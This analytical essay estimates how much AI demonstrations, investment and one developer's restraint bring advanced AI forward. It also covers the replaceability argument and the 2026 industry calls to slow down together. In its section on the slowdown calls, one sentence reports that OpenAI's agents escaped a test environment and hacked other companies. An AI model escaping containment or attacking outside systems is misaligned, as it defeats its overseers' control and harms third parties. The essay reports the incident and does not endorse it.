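The record since 2022 looks more like a surge than a lasting change in growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If it would have grown 2.5-fold in 2023 without the surge, then the surge made yearly additions 2.4 times as high as they would otherwise have been. At the later growth rate, that increase would have taken about 11 months.

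That is far more than either Christiano or Habryka estimated, but it assumes the two releases caused the entire surge. Nvidia's H100, a much better chip than its predecessor, reached customers at the same time. If additions would have grown fivefold anyway, the estimate falls to a little over two months. Most of the chips also went to uses other than frontier research. The 2.5-fold growth since 2024 could also be higher than it would have been without the releases, in which case the formula for a level shift misses part of their effect.

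Training runs show less of a change. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a single trend that spans the years before and after ChatGPT. But the 90% interval for that growth rate runs from fourfold to sixfold. A shift from fourfold to fivefold growth would be hard to detect in such data, even though it would bring a thousandfold increase 8 months sooner.

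Slower growth in compute can delay AI by much more than a few weeks. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies "time horizon", a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

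In their model, capability depends on the effective compute used for training, and algorithms improve through experiments that also use computing power. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the computing power for experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore also halves the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon.

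Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as their model requires, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. They then applied their model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend would suggest. By the same reasoning, if demonstrations keep investors from slowing their spending, they could bring these systems forward by years.

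### A developer's own inputs and its rivals' response

The formula for a level shift can also compare the direct and indirect effects of scaling early. In an invented example, a developer's own program raises the world's inputs to AI research by 2%. Its demonstration then leads investors and rivals to spend more, bringing the total increase to 12%. Inputs grow threefold a year.

The direct saving is ln(1.02) / ln(3) years, or 0.9 weeks. The full saving is ln(1.12) / ln(3) years, or 5.4 weeks, so the indirect saving is 4.4 weeks (the figures are rounded), almost five times the direct saving.

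G cancels out of this ratio, so two analysts could disagree about how fast inputs are growing, and therefore about how many weeks the demonstration saved, and still agree that the indirect effect was almost five times the direct one. They would only need to agree on how much the developer added and how much everyone else added in response.

The ratio changes if the two effects develop differently over time. Suppose the developer's 2% is a one-time rise, but its rivals' response raises the world's yearly growth from threefold to 3.1-fold. Over a thousandfold increase in inputs, that response saves 9.5 weeks, about ten times the direct effect. If the rivals' extra spending lasted only a year, the indirect effect could be smaller than the direct one.

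### What bends the formula

Research usually has diminishing returns, because teams working at the same time repeat one another's experiments and compete for the same good ideas. In the illustrative takeoff model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. This doesn't reduce the time that extra inputs save, because ordinary growth in inputs has the same diminishing returns. The extra 5% speeds up progress by only about 2.5%, but a year of fourfold growth only doubles its pace, so the extra inputs are still worth the same fraction of a year.

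Extra computing power needs time to have its full effect. Computing power in Gan's model grows fourfold a year, so the formula gives a saving of 1.8 weeks for a 5% increase. But Gan's takeoff lasts only 18 months, and solving the model's equations with 5% more computing power from the first day gives a saving of 1.2 weeks.

Diminishing returns reduce the saving further if the new inputs are less useful than the old ones. In the invented example, if half of the rivals' extra work repeated what others had done, inputs would effectively rise by 7% instead of 12%, and the indirect saving would fall from 4.4 weeks to 2.3. Companies can also buy chips faster than they can add experienced researchers. Whitfill and colleagues cite rough estimates of how much OpenAI's algorithmic progress depends on its staff, which has grown about 1.6-fold a year. With those estimates, if computing power is growing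 threefold a year, adding 5% more of it without extra staff saves 1.9 weeks, compared with 2.3 in the simple formula.

The supply of chips delays the effect of new money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer waits for computing power at different levels of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
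| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly a year to the wait. If advanced AI is three years away, money for a new factory comes too late to affect it, but renting chips can help almost at once. Epoch AI expected these waits to slow the growth of computing power soon and to delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The leading developers' spending had not slowed noticeably by late 2026. Building has also sometimes gone much faster than the table suggests. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data center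 in 122 days.

In the meantime, some of the money goes into higher prices. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, still could not meet demand for its newest chips and packaging in September 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. The company was considering charging a fifth more for its advanced packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Packaging is only part of the cost of a chip, but even a small price rise reduces the time saved. If 5% more spending raises the price of computing power by 3%, developers get only 1.9% more of it, and the saving at threefold growth falls from 2.3 weeks to 0.9.

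Surges that don't last save less time, as Christiano's separate estimate for a single year implied. If progress depends on all the research ever done and inputs triple every year, the most recent year accounts for two-thirds of the total. Spending 5% more for just that year makes the total 3.3% higher at the end of it, which puts progress about a week and a half ahead. A year later, the same extra research makes up only 1.1% of a much larger total, and the lead shrinks to half a week. After another year, the lead is little more than a day.

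Whether a surge lasts depends partly on how investors decide what to spend. If they put in more money whenever AI gets better, extra research this year leads to extra money next year, and the surge can turn into a level shift. If budgets follow a plan that nobody revises, the extra spending disappears. Christiano listed how investors make this decision among the things his estimate depended on, along with investment growth, diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people.

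As AI speeds up its own development by doing research, progress takes less calendar time, so a given increase in inputs saves fewer weeks, but each of those weeks covers more progress. In Gan's model, takeoff lasts 18 months and half of the capability gains come in the last 3, so a week near the end brings as much progress as several near the beginning.

How long a head start lasts depends on what limits research. If AI progress depended only on how good AI already was, reaching one stage a month early would make every later stage a month early too. But research also needs chips, and an early advance in AI doesn't make them arrive sooner. In Gan's model, takeoff starts when machine-learning engineering is automated. If a better method let a developer reach that point a month early with no extra chips, Gan's equations imply that AI that surpasses human scientists in every field would arrive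 only about a week and a half early, because the developer would have less computing power at each stage.

AI researchers tend to see chips as the tighter limit. Most researchers questioned for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint in a scenario where advanced AI speeds up their work. Whitfill and colleagues likewise assume that progress in algorithms depends on computing power. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. If the assumption is wrong, a small early push could save much more time than it does in their model.

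AI's part in research is already growing quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which can't continue for long. But this measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster their research goes, so using it as G would be a mistake.

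### Attributions that sum to too much

Christiano had a more general objection to the $10 billion. Many things affected how much companies invested in AI: OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising success of the design behind modern language models, the release of GPT-3, and the money startups were already making. Christiano said the sources of variance should add up to 100%, but if each of these gets credit for a very large effect, the total is far more than investment could plausibly have varied.

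In reply, Habryka guessed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation depends on which products succeed. With total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, product success would account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which he thought reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years.

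Christiano then pointed out a mistake in the original objection that had made Habryka's number look worse than it was. Effect sizes don't have to add up to 100% the way shares of variance do. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically is from its average. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, so its variance is 100² = 10,000 in squared billions. A hundred unrelated causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion have a combined variance of 100 × 10² = 10,000, which accounts for all the variance in investment. Ignoring signs, their effects add up to $1 trillion, ten times the standard deviation, but they partly cancel because some causes raise investment while others lower it.

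The correction makes a big difference to Habryka's budget. If the $50 billion to $125 billion is a standard deviation, an effect of $10 billion accounts for only 0.6% to 4% of the variance, instead of 8% to 20%, which leaves plenty of room for other causes. But the calculation works only for unrelated causes, and some on Christiano's list are clearly related, since the release of ChatGPT depended on OpenAI's existence.

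Another commenter showed that the impacts of related causes can add up to more than their total effect, even when each is estimated correctly. If two people found a company that neither would have founded alone, each is responsible for all of it by the counterfactual test, so their impacts add up to twice the company's total. In the same way, GPT-3 and ChatGPT could each account for most of an investment boom that needed both.

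Adding up separate estimates of the time each release saved can also give too small a total. Suppose either of two releases would have started a boom that brings advanced AI forward by six months. If one release is removed, the other still starts the boom, so each appears to save no time, although together they save six months. Estimating the combined effect of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore requires comparing the actual world with one in which none of them came out.

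## Whether it would have happened anyway

A developer accused of bringing advanced AI forward can reply that somebody else would have done the same at about the same time. This replaceability argument assumes that resources can move between developers. If one developer holds back, its investors can fund a rival, its researchers can work there, other companies can buy the chips it would have bought, and its customers can buy another model. Research then continues at almost the same pace and advanced AI arrives almost as soon, but the developer that held back has less say in how companies build it.

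When a developer exits, the delay to advanced AI depends on its share of the world's frontier research, s, and on the fraction of its resources that rivals take over, r. The exit lowers the world's research inputs by a fraction s × (1 − r). If a developer does 20% of the research and rivals take over 80% of its resources, inputs fall by 4%. With inputs tripling every year, that delays advanced AI by 1.9 weeks. If rivals took over nothing, the delay would be 10.6 weeks.

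Nobody has measured r, and it probably differs by resource. Investors can move money within weeks, and a company with spare data centers can soon find a tenant. Researchers are harder to replace, especially if they would leave the field rather than join a rival.

People often confuse the claim that a developer's exit today would change little with two broader claims: that someone was bound to invent advanced AI eventually, and that the date was nearly fixed. Each claim needs different evidence. An invention can be inevitable and still come ten years later than it might have. The date could have been far from fixed in 2019, when few companies wanted to train very large language models, and much harder to change in 2026. Even if one company's exit would now change little, governments or all the companies acting together might still be able to change the date.

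### Inevitable inventions can come late

Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, argued in a 2025 essay, "The future of AI is already written", that technologies appear more or less spontaneously once the conditions for them exist. It compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley and wrote that attempts to steer "will only delay the inevitable". Mechanize therefore concedes that people can change when a technology arrives, which is what a debate about timelines is about.

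Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the essay's determinism and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. Both sides have a business interest, since Mechanize sells the automation it calls inevitable and Drago co-founded a startup. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who accepts much of the determinism, points out that Mechanize argues at length that technology shapes society but spends only a paragraph and a half on why full automation would turn out well.

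The usual evidence for inevitability is multiple discovery, which is when people independently make the same discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples. Their list shows that many inventions did not depend on one particular person, but it is weaker evidence that the dates were fixed, because independent discoveries can come hours or decades apart. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on February 14, 1876, so the world would have lost little time without Bell. But Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed until Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reached similar results in 1900.

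Such lists also leave out inventions that only one person made. Some of these might have taken decades longer without that person. In other cases, rivals may have given up when they heard about the invention, so nobody can tell how close they were.

Large language models also needed funding. Bell could work with an assistant and a few rooms, but GPT-3 needed a company willing to spend tens of millions of dollars on an unproven idea. The fewer such companies there are, the more losing one delays a breakthrough. Suppose each developer has the same constant monthly chance of a breakthrough and would take an average of four years on its own. With n developers, the first breakthrough takes 48/n months on average, and removing one adds 48/(n × (n − 1)) months.

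| Number of developers | Average wait in months | Months added by removing one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

This leaves out two effects. The delay would be shorter because resources would move to the remaining developers, and longer because they could no longer learn from the missing one. But it shows why the same argument can be weak when two companies are trying and fairly strong when ten are.

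### A disagreement about Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a playbook of ways to reduce the risks of AI, one of which was to build a successful but careful AI company. In 2023, a commenter objected that such a company makes the leader "feel the heat", so that the leader develops AI faster and releases it with less care. Karnofsky agreed about the direction of the effect but thought it was small by default, because with many players there would be plenty of competitive pressure whatever any one of them did.

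The commenter replied that there were few players. They thought Google had not been a serious competitor for the past seven months, and nobody else had released anything as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Without Anthropic, in their view, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and then with a simpler version of GPT-4. The commenter guessed that over nine months, Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features and shortened timelines by three to five months. Most of that estimate rested on their belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic.

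Karnofsky doubted several steps of this, but mainly the last one. A company can release a product three months early without making advanced AI arrive three months early. The commenter thought three months was a minimum, because an early release also brings forward investment, demand for chips, the arrival of new talent and the use of AI to improve AI. Karnofsky answered that all these things would almost certainly happen before advanced AI arrived, so moving each of them forward by three months should move advanced AI forward by no more than three months.

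Karnofsky's limit holds if an early release only makes later growth start sooner. The compounding that the commenter described can exceed that limit if the release also makes growth permanently faster, for example by attracting a competitor that would otherwise never have existed. The commenter mentioned this possibility, arguing that one important new player shows others they can compete. Neither had data. Karnofsky also had a personal interest in the answer, since his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic and is its president.

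### If ChatGPT had come three months later

Karnofsky thought the fair comparison was a later ChatGPT release with GPT-4's date unchanged. For example, OpenAI could have released ChatGPT at the end of February 2023 instead of November 30, 2022, and still released GPT-4 on March 14. The effect of that delay depends on what determines investment, and Karnofsky described two possibilities.

Investment could depend on how much time has passed since ChatGPT's release. If so, ChatGPT causes as much excitement as the field can absorb, and afterward the only limit is how quickly people can raise money, change jobs and build data centers. Releasing ChatGPT three months later would then delay the whole sequence by three months, so a data center that would have opened in June 2024 would open in September.

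Even if the boom had started three months later, advanced AI would not necessarily arrive three months later, because research was already growing before the boom. Suppose, for illustration, that research inputs doubled every year before ChatGPT and tripled every year after it. Starting the boom three months late would leave inputs about 10% lower at every later date. The delay would be the time needed to make up that difference, which is 4.8 weeks at threefold annual growth. It would be the full three months only if inputs had not been growing before ChatGPT.

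Investment could instead depend on the most capable AI that investors can see. Investors would then have spent less from December to February, but the same amount as in the real world once GPT-4 came out, because they would have seen the same model. The only loss would be the extra research from those three months. With the same growth rates, and if spending caught up at once, that loss would equal about four days of research at the pace of spring 2023, or a day and a half at the pace a year later.

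Karnofsky guessed that the truth was between the two results. Construction takes time however impressive the models are, but he thought revenue mattered a great deal, and revenue depends partly on what the models can do. The midpoint is about two and a half weeks, within Christiano's guess of one to four weeks for ChatGPT's whole effect. The agreement means little, since both figures rest on guesses.

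Karnofsky also gave reasons to expect a result near the lower end. The companies that mattered most were already active before ChatGPT and had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4. Image generators such as Midjourney were also attracting investors. But the comparison assumes that GPT-4's release date would have stayed the same, which favors his side. If OpenAI had also released GPT-4 three months later, as the commenter believed it would have without Anthropic, investors would have had to wait for GPT-4 too.

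The date of the decision matters too. Karnofsky said he had been much more negative about the idea of a careful AI company in mid-2022, when he worried about this kind of acceleration. After ChatGPT, another impressive model added much less, because investors and rivals had already seen what ChatGPT could do. He thought the harm had kept falling since then, though he remained ambivalent. By this reasoning, "it would happen anyway" was a worse excuse before the boom than during it, and some developers helped make it true by contributing to the boom.

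### From OpenAI to Anthropic

A critic of Anthropic's founders argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 that they had their largest effect on timelines before they started the company. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most of the founders worked on the scaling-laws paper. The critic relied heavily on a book about OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues doubted that this would work, and others wanted to scale up more gradually.

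Hao's reporting also weakens the case that rivals were about to do the same. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, proposed combining the company's computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from their researchers. DeepMind's early work on scaling may have been less independent than it looks, because Irving had come from OpenAI with a memo arguing for the idea. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for.

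The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That is much longer than Cottier's six months, but the guess covers everything OpenAI did, not just the scaling laws and GPT-3, and it concerns the arrival of a popular product. The critic believes nobody can keep such systems safe, and warned that the post was not a balanced analysis. Still, the post's evidence that Google and Meta hesitated is a serious problem for the claim that the date was nearly fixed in 2020.

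According to Hao, Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it would have time to make the model safe. OpenAI instead offered GPT-3 to outside developers soon after publishing the paper. A researcher who scales up a model to gain time for safety may not be the person who decides what happens to it.

The closest thing to a test of what one developer's restraint achieves came in 2022, when Anthropic chose to hold back the first version of Claude. OpenAI released ChatGPT roughly half a year after Anthropic had trained its model. If releasing Claude in August would have started the same boom, Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom by about three months. In the examples above, a delay of that length postponed advanced AI by between a few days and five weeks.

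The restraint may have gained less than that. Claude might not have become as popular as ChatGPT, and competitors can feel pressure from a model before its release, as OpenAI did when it feared rival chatbots. Waiting also did not ruin Anthropic, which was winning the AI race by September 2026, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). A developer can apparently hold back for a while and catch up later, which makes restraint less harmful to the developer than the replaceability argument suggests but also limits how much time restraint gains.

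### Would it matter if the worried people left?

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and defended the choice that July in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Asked whether other companies would slow down if Anthropic dropped out, he considered a more extreme case, in which everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous and wants the world to go much slower stays away from AI companies. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down".

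He thought other companies would take all of the investment and much of the talent, but that some people work on making AI more capable only because they care about safety. Their absence would cause most of the slowdown. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but thought losing a careful competitor's safety work would make the result worse overall.

Karnofsky thought that too many AI companies simply wanted to win for their situation to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would like to slow down but none will do so alone. Some did not believe in the danger, and others might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history. He thought such companies would be delighted if Anthropic left.

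He gave no figure for "slight", and he could hardly be neutral. As 80,000 Hours points out, his wife's position gives him a large financial stake in Anthropic, and nobody would see him as independent no matter where he worked. The claim is plausible for 2025, when several rich companies were already committed to building advanced AI. But it is weak evidence about 2019, when people worried about AI were among the few who wanted to train very large language models.

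Later in 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expressed more unease about Anthropic's effect in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thought the company probably did more good than harm. As a leading developer, it could study dangerous behavior in the newest models, share the evidence and support regulation, which he thought outweighed its "marginal role" in speeding up the race. A world without Anthropic seemed worse to him, but he added that the comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead.

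Carlsmith was about to start work at Anthropic and already owned shares in companies that profit from AI, so his concessions are more informative than his conclusion. He agreed that Anthropic's researchers had played a meaningful part in accelerating AI, citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought the benefits of superintelligence did not justify building it with current knowledge. In his view, the only good reason to try was that someone else might build it anyway, and the obvious remedy was to prevent everyone from doing so.

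Carlsmith did not think this meant Anthropic should shut down on its own. One argument for doing so is that a company should follow the policy it wants every company to follow, since similar companies may reason the same way and reach the same decision. Carlsmith answered that some competitors plan to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so their decisions don't follow the same reasoning. He accepted that Anthropic might at some point be right to drop out alone.

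### Five developers with the same excuse

Suppose five equal developers do all of the world's frontier research, and inputs triple every year. Each considers halving its research, which would then grow at the old rate from that lower level. Developers that don't cut replace 80% of the research that the others give up. If all five cut, none of it is replaced.

| Developers that cut their research in half | Research inputs left | Delay in weeks |
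|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 96% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 94% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 92% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 50% | 33 |

Each of the five developers can truthfully say that cutting its research alone would delay advanced AI by only a week. Those delays add up to five weeks, but if all five cut their research, the delay would be 33 weeks. No developer counts the other 28 weeks as part of its own effect, because each assumes that the other four would carry on and take over what it gives up.

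A developer's marginal effect is what changes if it alone acts differently, while the joint effect is what changes if the whole group does. "It would have happened anyway" is a claim about marginal effects, and it can be true of each of the five developers even though together they set the pace. Dividing the joint effect equally would make each responsible for 6.6 weeks, though none could cause that delay alone.

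The effect of one developer's restraint also depends on what the others are doing. If four developers have already cut their research, the fifth can add 29 weeks of delay by joining them. An agreement therefore changes how much each member's restraint achieves. A company that considers lone restraint pointless has a good reason to sign an agreement that binds its competitors. If it refuses, the belief that others would do the work anyway was not its real reason for continuing.

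The table also supports part of Karnofsky's view. One company that wants to race can offset most of what the other four give up, so an agreement gains little unless it also binds companies that don't want to join. The example exaggerates this, because that company would have to grow to 2.6 times its size and could not find enough experienced staff or working data centers for some time. The other four would therefore gain more than four weeks.

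### The calls for a collective slowdown

In 2026, developers began to ask for such an agreement. In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

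A week after that disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,324 signatures by August 2, according to Willison. Amodei and Pachocki were among the signers. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted to prepare the means to slow down together and were not yet asking anyone to do so. No company could build those means alone, because each would need a way to check what its rivals were doing.

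In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but Amodei wrote that the other two required coordination.

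Amodei thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because people could learn little about the dangers from the weak models available then. He now believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This matters for replaceability as well as safety, because a developer that expected no benefit from extra time had little reason to seek an agreement.

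*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk also responded favorably. Their support counts against Karnofsky's claim that the race is not a coordination problem, at least for the companies they lead. The evidence is weak, though, because a chief executive loses little by supporting a slowdown that may never happen.

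David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). A company does not need permission to slow down alone, but in the five-developer example, doing so gains only a week. Competitors that agree to limit what they develop may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver. Sacks's question is harder to answer for measures a company could take by itself. OpenAI seemed to accept this, since Altman said the company would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

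*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by late November, Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness also limits how much the delay can postpone the first model at the new level. If a rival is four weeks behind Anthropic, that model arrives four weeks later instead of six, and if the rival is ahead, the delay doesn't change when it arrives.

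Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference fits the replaceability argument, since a company can accept a much longer wait if its competitors have to wait too.

Several critics distrust the motives behind these proposals. Sacks described the alarm as a political ploy by the major companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want rules that protect their position and keep out new competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because a limit on everyone's speed appeals most to whoever is ahead, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. Self-interest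 is a reason to let someone else design a slowdown, though it doesn't make a slowdown ineffective. Karpf also questions whether the industry should police itself at all. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), a group of state lawmakers also said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but they wanted the developers to agree on a framework immediately.

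Amodei hopes that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a successful company's safety practices, and he argues that this works best if the company leads. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore gets its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that it could set a good example from second place. If Anthropic's lead speeds up its rivals, the company is not fully replaceable. Its exit would remove that pressure along with its own research, so the formula s × (1 − r) would understate the delay.

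An agreement among American companies would still leave out Chinese developers. They could not easily take over American staff, chips and investors, so they would replace less of the lost research than a company in California would. But their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If every American developer stopped and Chinese developers kept their pace, they would match the last American models about seven months later and could then move past them. They might take longer without new American models to learn from. Even so, a halt by American companies alone might not provide the year or two that Amodei wants.

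## Why forecasting models based on computing power capture these effects badly

In a compute-centric model, an AI's capability depends on the effective compute that developers use to train it. Investment is one of the main inputs, but forecasters built these models to predict when advanced AI will arrive and mostly left out why investors change their minds. This makes the models poorly suited to estimating how much sooner a demonstration brings advanced AI.

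### From dollars to a date

The effective compute behind the largest training run is the product of three factors:

effective compute = dollars spent × computing per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

A forecaster estimates how much effective compute advanced AI requires, projects the three factors forward, and finds the year when their product meets the requirement. Ajeya Cotra set the pattern in a 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra based the requirement on the computing needed to train something like a human brain, and arrived at a median date of 2050.

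Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* summarizes Cotra's best guesses. Spending on the largest training run at first doubles every two and a half years, and so does computing per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years. Each factor grows by about 32% a year, so together they increase effective compute about 2.3-fold a year.

Training Google's language model PaLM, the largest publicly known training run in mid-2022, took about 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Davidson's median guess was that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10³⁶, or 500 billion times as many. If higher spending and better chips and algorithms together increase effective computing power 2.3-fold a year, reaching that level takes 32 years. If spending stayed flat while chips and algorithms kept improving, it would take 48. The assumed growth in spending therefore brings the date forward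 by 16 years, but the calculation doesn't include the reasons spending would grow.

### Investment as a fixed input

In Cotra's forecast, spending doubles on a fixed schedule until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows by 3% a year. New releases and disappointments don't change this schedule. A user could add one unusually large training run to see its direct effect, but everyone else's spending would not change in response, so the run's indirect effect is zero by assumption.

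The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is newer and includes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Its forecasters estimate the requirement by extrapolating AI's performance on programming tasks, which they consider better evidence than comparisons with the brain. But the model still uses projections of the leading developer's computing power and staff that the forecasters make in advance.

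Those projections matter a good deal. When the group replaced its earlier model, its forecast for AI that outperforms the best human programmers moved about five years later. About one of those years came from projecting slower growth in the leading developer's computing power and staff. A demonstration that changed investment by a similar amount could presumably also move the date by about a year, but a user would have to work out the change separately and enter it by hand.

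The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two ways of estimating the requirement but kept the input projections from December 2025, although one of the three forecasters had since come to expect more capital spending. One of the new methods uses the leading company's revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The forecasters guess how much the company will be earning when AI can do all of its coding, then work back to the implied capability. Because they use revenue only to estimate capability, higher revenue in the model does not add computing power, although in reality revenue also pays for chips and attracts investors.

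The 2026 version can also simulate policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. This helps estimate the direct effect of a cut, but the user still has to decide how much of the loss investors and rivals would make up.

Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's spending forecasts as given. OpenAI could plan to spend so much partly because ChatGPT had brought it customers and investors, so those forecasts already include some of ChatGPT's effect.

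### Investment that jumps at a threshold

In Davidson's model, spending responds to progress in AI only once. It accelerates at "wake-up", when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by how much people earn from doing them. The table shows yearly growth rates, converted from Davidson's continuous ones.

| Type of spending | Growth per year before wake-up | Growth per year after wake-up |
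|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | about 2.1-fold until 2030 | about 2.6-fold, later 1.25-fold |
| Research on chips | 5% | 19% |
| Research on AI software | 22% | 28% |

Davidson expected the cost of the largest training run to rise 400-fold, from about $10 million for PaLM to about $4 billion in 2030, which gives the 2.1-fold figure. After that, if wake-up had not happened, the largest run would grow only as fast as the world's total computing power.

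After wake-up, Davidson expected the world's supply of chips to grow by about 25% a year, based on munitions production in the Second World War, the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC and the time needed to build a chip factory. The largest training run would grow faster than that by using a bigger share of the chips, until it reached about a tenth of the world's computing power. After that, it could grow only as fast as the supply. Davidson called the estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

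"Wake-up" accelerates spending only relative to the slower growth that Davidson expected before it. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put past growth in spending on the largest training runs at about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year. Even after wake-up, spending would grow more slowly than in the previous decade.

Wake-up in the model also changes only growth rates. Davidson worried that this was too cautious, because spending might jump all at once. The difference is especially large for chip research, where Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending had led to about five doublings in computing per dollar. If yearly spending starts to grow faster, growth in cumulative spending speeds up only gradually, so computing per dollar takes more than ten years to reach its new pace of improvement. A sudden jump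 in spending would shorten that delay.

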